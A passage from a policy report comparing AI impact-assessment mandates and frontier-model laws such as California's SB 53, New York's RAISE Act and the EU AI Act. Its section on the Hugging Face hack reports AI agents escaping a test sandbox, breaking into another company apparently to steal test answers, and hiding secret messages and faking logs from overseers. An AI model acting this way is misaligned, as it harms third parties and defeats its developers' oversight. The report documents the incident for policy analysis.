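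But this process needs auditors who will state an interpretation and defend it. If they adopt the client's definitions and stay silent during investigations, another round adds little. The clearest standard so far came from the Commission's own guidelines on protecting children. Companies now measure themselves against it, and KPMG expects it to become the main benchmark for audits on that subject. The Temu decision may set a similar standard for risk assessments, because it shows other companies that general information about their industry is not enough.

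Even a clear standard and a critical auditor may not change a company's decision. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Pornhub in March 2026 but had not reached a final decision by early November.

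## What separated the mandates that changed decisions from those that did not

Most of the mandates described so far let the organisations they bind make the first decision about scope. They differ more in who checks the work and what happens after a failure.

| Mandate | Who decides whether it applies | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | An expert the department chooses, from Level II upwards | Internal penalties, unused in the first three years |
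| US inventories | The agency | GAO and inspectors general, occasionally | A recommendation |
| US minimum practices | The agency | A colleague who did not develop the system | The agency must stop the use, unless it grants itself a waiver |
| New York's hiring law | The employer | An auditor the employer chooses, then the city | Daily fines for missing documents, nothing for a bad result |
| British register | The department | Nobody regularly | Criticism from MPs |
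| Dutch register | The public body | The Court of Audit, occasionally | Criticism from the auditors |
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission | An auditor the company pays, then the Commission | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |

The strongest evidence from each case is uneven.

| Mandate | Coverage | Filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | No public list of covered systems | 22 assessments by August 2024 | None traced to an assessment |
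| US inventories | The FBI had approved 139 uses and listed 50 | 3,611 entries in 2025 | Homeland Security improved its checks on one cybersecurity tool |
| US minimum practices | Agencies ruled out 110 uses in the presumed categories | More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some safeguard information | Veterans Affairs took four uses out of deployment |
| New York's hiring law | Nobody knows how many employers it covers | 18 audits from 391 employers | One employer said it had stopped using its tools in New York |
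| British register | No independent count | 136 records | None traced to an entry |
| Dutch register | 433 AI systems reported to the Court of Audit | 5% of those were in the register | None traced to an entry |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission publishes the list | 23 of 25 audit reports | TikTok withdrew its Lite rewards |

Nobody has shown that people fared better because of any of these rules. The closest things to a measure of effect are two baselines that someone could measure again: how long honest claimants waited when the British fraud model flagged them, and how many dangerous products test buyers found on Temu.

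Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the mandates also differ in age, country and budget. The cases are more useful for finding counterexamples to explanations than for ranking them.

### Who has the last word on scope

The EU's platform law stands out in both tables. The Commission names the services the law covers, nearly all of them filed their audits, and the law produced the most easily traced change. This could suggest that the other mandates are less effective because organizations decide for themselves whether they are covered.

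TikTok and managers at the US Small Business Administration each made the first decision about what their mandates covered. TikTok launched the Lite rewards without the required assessment and suspended them only when the European Commission threatened to act. The Small Business Administration's inspector general also disagreed with managers about scope, but could only recommend a better process for classifying tools. The important difference is probably that the Commission could overrule the first decision and the inspector general could not.

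### Access to results

Register entries have rarely led to changes. The people who exposed problems usually had evidence of how a system worked in practice, like GAO's auditors at Homeland Security or the British charity that obtained the Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis of bias.

Access does not always lead to action. New York City declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the State Comptroller had found. Access therefore better explains how outsiders found problems than why organisations acted on them.

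### Penalties on paper and penalties in use

Environmental law offers the longest test of enforcement. The 1970 US act that introduced impact statements gave nobody the job of overseeing them, and many agencies resisted. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that agency employees credit the act's later success to oversight that Congress had not planned. Courts halted projects with costly injunctions, and a White House council issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Privacy assessments, which Congress modelled roughly on environmental ones, had no such oversight, and by 2008 nobody had challenged one in court.

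Penalties seem to do little when nobody imposes them. New York's law provides for daily fines, but researchers knew of no enforcement action under it by mid-2025. US agencies must stop non-compliant uses, but they enforce that duty themselves.

Even real penalties don't always work. Pornhub failed its audit on protecting minors two years in a row and still refused to verify ages across its site. Some organisations act without a regulator's order. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, promised to retrain its fraud model.

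### One privacy law, two agencies

Bamberger and Mulligan's study is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because two agencies applied the same 2002 law to the same technology. The law requires a federal agency to assess a system's privacy risks before developing or buying it. The Office of Management and Budget's instructions also require the agency to consider alternatives and state which choices it made because of the assessment.

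In the mid-2000s the State Department wanted to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which scanners can read from a distance, into American passports. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, for use in US-VISIT, its programme for recording arrivals and departures.

The State Department's assessment was a page and a half long and did not mention RFID. Since January 2003, staff had been discussing the danger that a stranger could secretly read the passport's chip, but they ordered no tests until February 2005, several months after the assessment. The department proposed to leave the data unencrypted because the passport's data page already showed the same details, but a stranger could read the chip without opening the passport.

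DHS wrote two assessments of US-VISIT, totaling about 40 pages, that described how data moved through the system and set out countermeasures to the threats. The department's chief privacy officer met with privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns influenced later assessments and the final design. The chip in a visitor's form would hold only a number linked to a DHS database, so a stranger who read it would not learn the visitor's name.

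Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for the difference:

- **An independent senior official.** Congress had created the post of privacy officer at DHS by statute. Its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary and kept DHS and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments. At the State Department, the senior official responsible for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had other duties.
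- **Expert staff in the right places.** Kelly hired lawyers and technologists with experience in privacy. Individual programmes, including US-VISIT, had their own privacy officers.
- **An outside audience.** Kelly persuaded the secretary to set up a committee of outside experts. It met quarterly, set its own agenda and questioned DHS officials about their projects.

The contrast went beyond these two projects. CDT (2008), a digital rights group, told the Senate that assessments at agencies such as DHS were 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were one or two pages.

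However, the comparison cannot separate the three explanations, because Kelly was behind all of them. DHS was also new, so she did not have to overcome settled department-wide habits. Its overall record was not good either. According to the government's report for fiscal year 2006, DHS lacked a compliant privacy assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. After Kelly resigned, the post was vacant for ten months, and her successor had less expertise and weaker ties to privacy specialists outside government. Expertise seems to have produced good work when a particular official had authority and took an interest, which is hard to ensure by statute.

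The two agencies' decisions also differed less than their documents did. After public criticism, the State Department added shielding to the passport cover, a code to lock out unauthorised readers, and encryption. DHS abandoned its chips in 2007 because, as GAO had pointed out, they could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments greatly helped people examine the programme, but the technical failure alone might have been enough to end it. Their study is therefore much better evidence that expertise improves an assessment than that it changes a decision.

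### Early and late assessments

The passport project suggests one reason timing matters. Critics could comment only after the department had chosen an RFID chip. The department added protections, which delayed the passport by a year, but never considered whether RFID was the right technology. Bamberger and Mulligan expect late public comments to produce marginal changes like these.

US-VISIT fits the explanation less well. DHS published its first assessment on 4 January 2004, when it first deployed the system, although the law requires agencies to assess a system before developing or buying it. A month earlier, Senator Joe Lieberman, the law's author, had complained that the assessment was missing. The chips belonged to a later phase, so DHS could still apply what it had learned to them.

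It is easier to give up a system before spending much money on it or building routines around it. Among the newer cases, Amsterdam scrapped its welfare tool during a pilot and TikTok dropped a feature it had just launched, while ICE kept using its face-matching app for months with its assessment unfinished. But Rotterdam stopped a model it was already using, and ICE retired a risk score that was about seven years old. Ideas that officials dropped at the planning stage are mostly missing from the record.

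The TikTok Lite case fits several explanations equally well. The feature was new, the Commission could overrule TikTok on scope, and it could impose a large fine. Comparing the case with the others can't show which of these mattered most.

The pattern with the fewest exceptions is that decisions changed when somebody who did not need the system to succeed learned how it worked in practice and could impose consequences for ignoring the findings. The Commission had both the information and the power to do this with TikTok. At DHS, Kelly had inside knowledge and the secretary's support. In Britain, a charity got the information and MPs applied the pressure. Amsterdam is an exception, because the city tested its own tool and withdrew it. The pattern is also easy to see in hindsight, since researchers learn most about the cases in which somebody outside the programme took an interest.

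### Colorado's law, repealed before it took effect

Some mandates never took effect, so their influence on decisions could not be tested. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, by the law firm Constangy, describes as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. From February 2026, companies would have had to manage the risks of AI used in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, and to write impact assessments.

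Technology companies objected that the law was too strict and would hold back innovation. During a special session in August 2025, lawmakers seemed close to a deal with industry and consumer advocates on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday morning, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The legislature then postponed the law to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, an original cosponsor of the bill, withdrew her name in protest, saying that big technology companies did not want compromise or any liability.

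Colorado replaced the law before June. xAI sued, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to begin enforcing the law. The order also covers any law amending the original, and lasts until the attorney general has finished writing the rules and the court has ruled, according to the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

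As of December 2026, the 2024 law has been replaced without ever applying to anyone, and the main duties under the new law begin on 1 January 2027. Enforcement will start later than that unless the court has ruled by then.

The law firm Lathrop GPM says the replacement shifts from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people that it uses the software. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". On request, it must generally name the software and its version, which New York's audits often omit.

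Someone who has been refused a loan, like the Canadian visa applicants on Reddit, may find an explanation of the decision more useful than an impact assessment. But an explanation of one decision can't show that software rejects one group twice as often as another. The new law also excludes many activities related to fraud prevention, so it might not cover the benefit office's fraud score.

The dispute continued after the law was replaced. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Sequeira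 (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that in July the Trump administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal against state AI rules.

### What compliance would have cost

Cost was one of the governor's main arguments for reopening the law in 2025. According to KOAA, a Colorado television station, his call for the special session said the law "inadvertently imposes high costs" on the state, local governments and businesses. A state presentation put the cost to state agencies at $2.5 million to $5 million. This stunned Titone, because the legislature's analysts had budgeted nothing for agencies in 2024.

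The gap came largely from different readings of the law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2024) assumed the law did not clearly apply to existing state systems, most of which follow rules that people wrote. The Judicial Department thought it covered any work a computer did without a human, including in the probation service. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), many common software products had added generative AI by August 2025, and agencies still disagreed about what the law covered.

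| Source and date | Rule | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative analysts, 2024 | The 2024 law | Nothing |
| Judicial Department, 2024 | The 2024 law | $673,957 in the first year and $650,241 in the second, for that department alone |
| State presentation, 2025 | The 2024 law | $2.5 million to $5 million |
| Legislative analysts, August 2025 | A proposed replacement that did not pass | At least $4.4 million in the first year, then at least $7.1 million a year |
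| Legislative analysts, May 2026 | The replacement that passed | $56,286, once |

A cost estimate therefore depends on the same unknown total as a compliance rate. A department that hopes for extra staff has a reason to read a rule broadly, while one that must pay for compliance itself has a reason to read it narrowly. The Judicial Department may have read the rule broadly out of caution, but it also asked for seven posts, and lawmakers gave it half of one.

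The August 2025 estimate is the most detailed. The proposed bill would have made agencies give each person a list of 20 personal characteristics that had influenced the decision. For the probation system, the analysts assumed that this would affect 71,000 people a year, that a tenth of them would challenge the results, and that each challenge would take 90 minutes. The challenges would therefore take 10,650 hours a year, or about six full-time staff, and another seven would handle the disclosures. The department's total cost would have been $1.7 million a year, or about $24 per person. Nearly all the staff would have been informing people or handling their challenges.

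The final figure of $56,286 covers writing the rules. The analysts assumed that agencies' existing budgets were enough to begin complying, so the figure does not show that lawmakers removed almost all of the cost.

The costs to businesses are even less clear. Crenshaw complained that the attorney general's office had not published any quantitative analysis of them. The complaint was reasonable, but the lack of analysis also makes the governor's claim of high costs hard to check.

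### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has a similar duty, though the Commission has tried to delay its start. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator of the results.

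The 2024 Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as these to December 2027 at the latest, arguing that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. If that postponement is in force, nobody has yet had to write an assessment under Article 27. Otherwise, the duty is four months old, too recent to show whether it changes decisions.

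Strong mandates can survive. The Digital Services Act has the largest penalties of any mandate here and is in active use. In the US, though, weak mandates have fared better. The US inventories, which require little of agencies, have lasted since President Trump's first term, while the US minimum practices lost their required tests for discrimination in 2025, and New York officials narrowed the hiring law before they began enforcing it. Colorado's law did not survive. It would have affected employers, lenders and landlords across the state, whereas the Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on a few very large companies. That difference may partly explain why only the EU law survived, though EU and Colorado politics differ in many other ways.

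### Paperwork as cover, or value that arrives late

The harshest criticism of these mandates is that they produce paperwork that protects whoever files it. An organisation can answer a complaint by pointing to its completed form. ICE reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for its face-matching app but gave no results. The State Department reported privacy assessments for 151% of its covered systems, a figure caused by a difference in terminology. Its passport assessment left out the chip. On this view, a mandate can be worse than no mandate because it makes a system look safe and removes the pressure for a real safeguard.

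The evidence for that last step is thin. To establish it, someone would have to show that critics would have stopped a particular system if it had not been assessed. Organisations also don't always behave as if these documents protect them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions resisted publishing its analysis of bias, and some New York employers paid for audits and then declined to post them. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because if organisations withhold the damaging documents, the ones they publish are those most useful for deflecting criticism.

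Over a longer period, mandates may build skills and records that become useful only later. Environmental law is again the best example. In 1973 the legal scholar Joseph Sax predicted that laws like the environmental act would produce little except "fodder for law review writers" and work for consultants. Many people inside and outside government later came to believe that the act had made environmental values part of how agencies work.

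Records can also become useful in ways the people who wrote them did not intend. Meta's first four annual risk assessments all listed scam advertisements, and the Commission cited this when it preliminarily found the company in breach. Colorado's law had some effect even though it was repealed, because the state's technology office prepared for it by cataloguing software with AI features and evaluating the risks.

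The classroom experiment by Johnson and Heidari provides a little direct evidence about skills. After students filled in an assessment form, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and more of them suggested specific remedies instead of just naming problems. The researchers did not test whether these changes were statistically significant, and a single class cannot show whether the skills last.

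Waiting for a mandate to work is easier to justify where somebody outside the organisation can enforce it. Environmental impact statements gained influence because courts and a White House council began to insist on them within a few years, and time alone might have achieved little. Canada's directive has been in force for more than seven years without a documented case of an assessment changing a system. Organisations can also lose skills when people leave, as DHS did after Kelly resigned. Records should outlast staff, but several New York employers overwrote their old audits.

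## What the law now requires of frontier model developers

Most earlier mandates bind the organisation that uses a system on people, such as a department or an employer. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules that bind the company that trains the model. These rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers identify mainly by the computing power used to train them.

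### Why the duties fall on the developer

An organisation that uses somebody else's software often cannot answer questions about it, as New York's bias auditors found. This problem is greater with a frontier model, because thousands of companies may build products on it without knowing how its developer trained it or what dangerous abilities turned up in testing. A model can also cause harm during testing, before it has any customers.

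*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

California's law also addresses a different kind of harm, catastrophic risk, which is the chance that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

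If the benefit office built its fraud score on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to consider whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether the score flags honest claimants. Any duty to check for such errors would still come from rules that apply to the office.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 on further training exceeds the threshold. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in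 the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- summarise in each transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
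- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are enough. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called this "a very light-touch approach". The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but the developer does not have to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

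According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish reports and disclose incidents.

A developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to write a vague one. A promise to halt a release if a model passes a named test is much easier to enforce than a promise to consider appropriate measures. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

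The thresholds let companies classify themselves to some extent, since outsiders cannot see how many operations a company used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet had to comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws use the same computing threshold and, according to National Law Review's *New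 York's RAISE Act* (2026), the same revenue threshold.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will have to file disclosures with the state, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, can write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

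New York's legislature at first included a requirement for an outside audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois kept such a requirement in the law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Most of that law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits start a year later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

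The Illinois auditor must identify material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and to give the report to a state agency and the attorney general (Cooley, 2026). The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

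The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a wider range of models and harms. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. It has no revenue test. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

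Systemic risk includes effects that can spread at scale and seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

The details are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, but those that sign can use it to show compliance, and the rest must do so another way. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Cohere have signed, according to the blog Control Plane Labs. Meta refused in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

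Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, much as in California, and, for each model, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office and publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter singles out the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

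The law also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations can test frontier models.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation |
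| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses any | Developer discloses any | Required under the code, with exceptions |
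| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, equal to the penalty for 600 violations in California. The 2024 Act let the Commission begin imposing the EU fines on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not these duties.

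### Frameworks on file, and disputes about what they promise

Large developers have generally produced the required frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. Both companies also keep an older voluntary policy. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce. Companies still must not make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

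The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the high level of cybersecurity risk, without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework at the time called for at that level (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards were meant to stop models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous, and that no independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

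Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Model Republic asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. A gain that large looks material, though a better reasoning score doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. SB 53 doesn't settle such cases, because it leaves each developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

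The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

None of this evidence establishes a compliance rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law gives nobody a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders know even less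 about compliance in the EU, because the main documents go to the AI Office.

### The Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they found a flaw in the one service connecting it to the outside and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 software agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

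Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any from the hack.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The law exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reports that this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.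 Snow had spoken more than two weeks before that report, though OpenAI may have told the state about this privately. If the exception doesn't apply, the deception would still have to show materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law provides no way of measuring.

New York's and Illinois's laws would not have required a report either, according to AEI, a think tank. The EU's code might have, since it calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made one. Reports under California's law are also exempt from public records requests, and the public would have learned of a reportable incident only through an anonymised yearly summary.

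California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes his accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. The suit concerns OpenAI's conduct rather than a missing document, so it is weak evidence that SB 53's disclosure duties work. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

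### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the public detail about the hack came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

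Two developers have since made more lasting arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their powers, because a bank regulator can order changes, while METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

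OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

| Document | Who publishes it | What the developer can withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|
| California framework and transparency reports | The developer | Trade secrets and security details, with a justification |
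| California incident reports and internal-use summaries | Nobody | The public has no right to see them |
| Illinois audit reports, from 2028 | The developer | It publishes a redacted version |
| EU frameworks and model reports | The developer, in summary and only where necessary | Commercially sensitive and security details |
| METR's reports on Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
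| Embedded assessors' reports on OpenAI | The assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Both arrangements go further than any US law in force, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outside assessors access. They also let the assessors publish their own findings, while a New York employer can pay for a bias audit and then decline to post it. The agreed scope may limit OpenAI's assessors more than redactions do, because a redaction hides only part of a finding, while nobody makes a finding on a question that is out of scope. Both arrangements are voluntary, so neither SB 53 nor the EU code would stop a company from ending one after an embarrassing report.

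### Federal opposition and proposed changes

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only a court or Congress could override one. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that Congress still seemed unable to agree on AI rules in December 2026. The administration has instead set out a framework for developers to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

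If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state to let developers follow the federal rules instead.

Since the hack, pressure in California has been for stronger rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks without requiring developers to submit to them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November his administration recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s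 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Those recommendations are not law. On 7 December, legislators introduced several bills for the 2027 session. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, and that SB 27 is a much more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. The legislature will also consider a proposal to require independent safety auditors embedded in the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

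## How this record bears on requirements for more capable AI

If a law required only that "developers shall assess models that pose significant risk", developers would decide which models count, who assesses them and what follows from a bad result. Earlier mandates left similar gaps, and organisations took advantage of many of them. Legislators could close the gaps one at a time, but the evidence is much stronger for some fixes than for others, and no government has tried them all together.

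### Which models count

"Significant risk" is circular, because a developer can't know whether a model poses significant risk until it has assessed the model. It also invites the kind of argument that the US "principal basis" test produced, when managers at the Small Business Administration decided that a fraud-detection pilot was not high-impact. A better trigger is one that a regulator can check:

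> (1) A developer must assess any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and any other model the regulator designates. It must do this before releasing the model or using it internally for anything except testing.

The EU's platform law is fairly good evidence for this change. The European Commission names the services covered, so outsiders can count missing audits, which they can't do in New York. However, the EU's list only made compliance easier to measure and did not make the auditors any bolder.

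Computing power is also an imperfect sign of danger. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, so the clause lets the regulator designate models, as the EU does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, instead defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition follows ability more closely, but developers could dispute which tests measure performance.

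The second sentence of the clause covers models that a company does not release. The newsletter writer Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules but thinks it practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop the next ones. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The clause does not specify either.

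### When a developer says it is exempt

Even with a numerical threshold, a developer may decide that an update is too small to need a new assessment, and outsiders can't tell from a missing assessment whether one was required. Researchers studying New York's law had the same problem with employers that published nothing.

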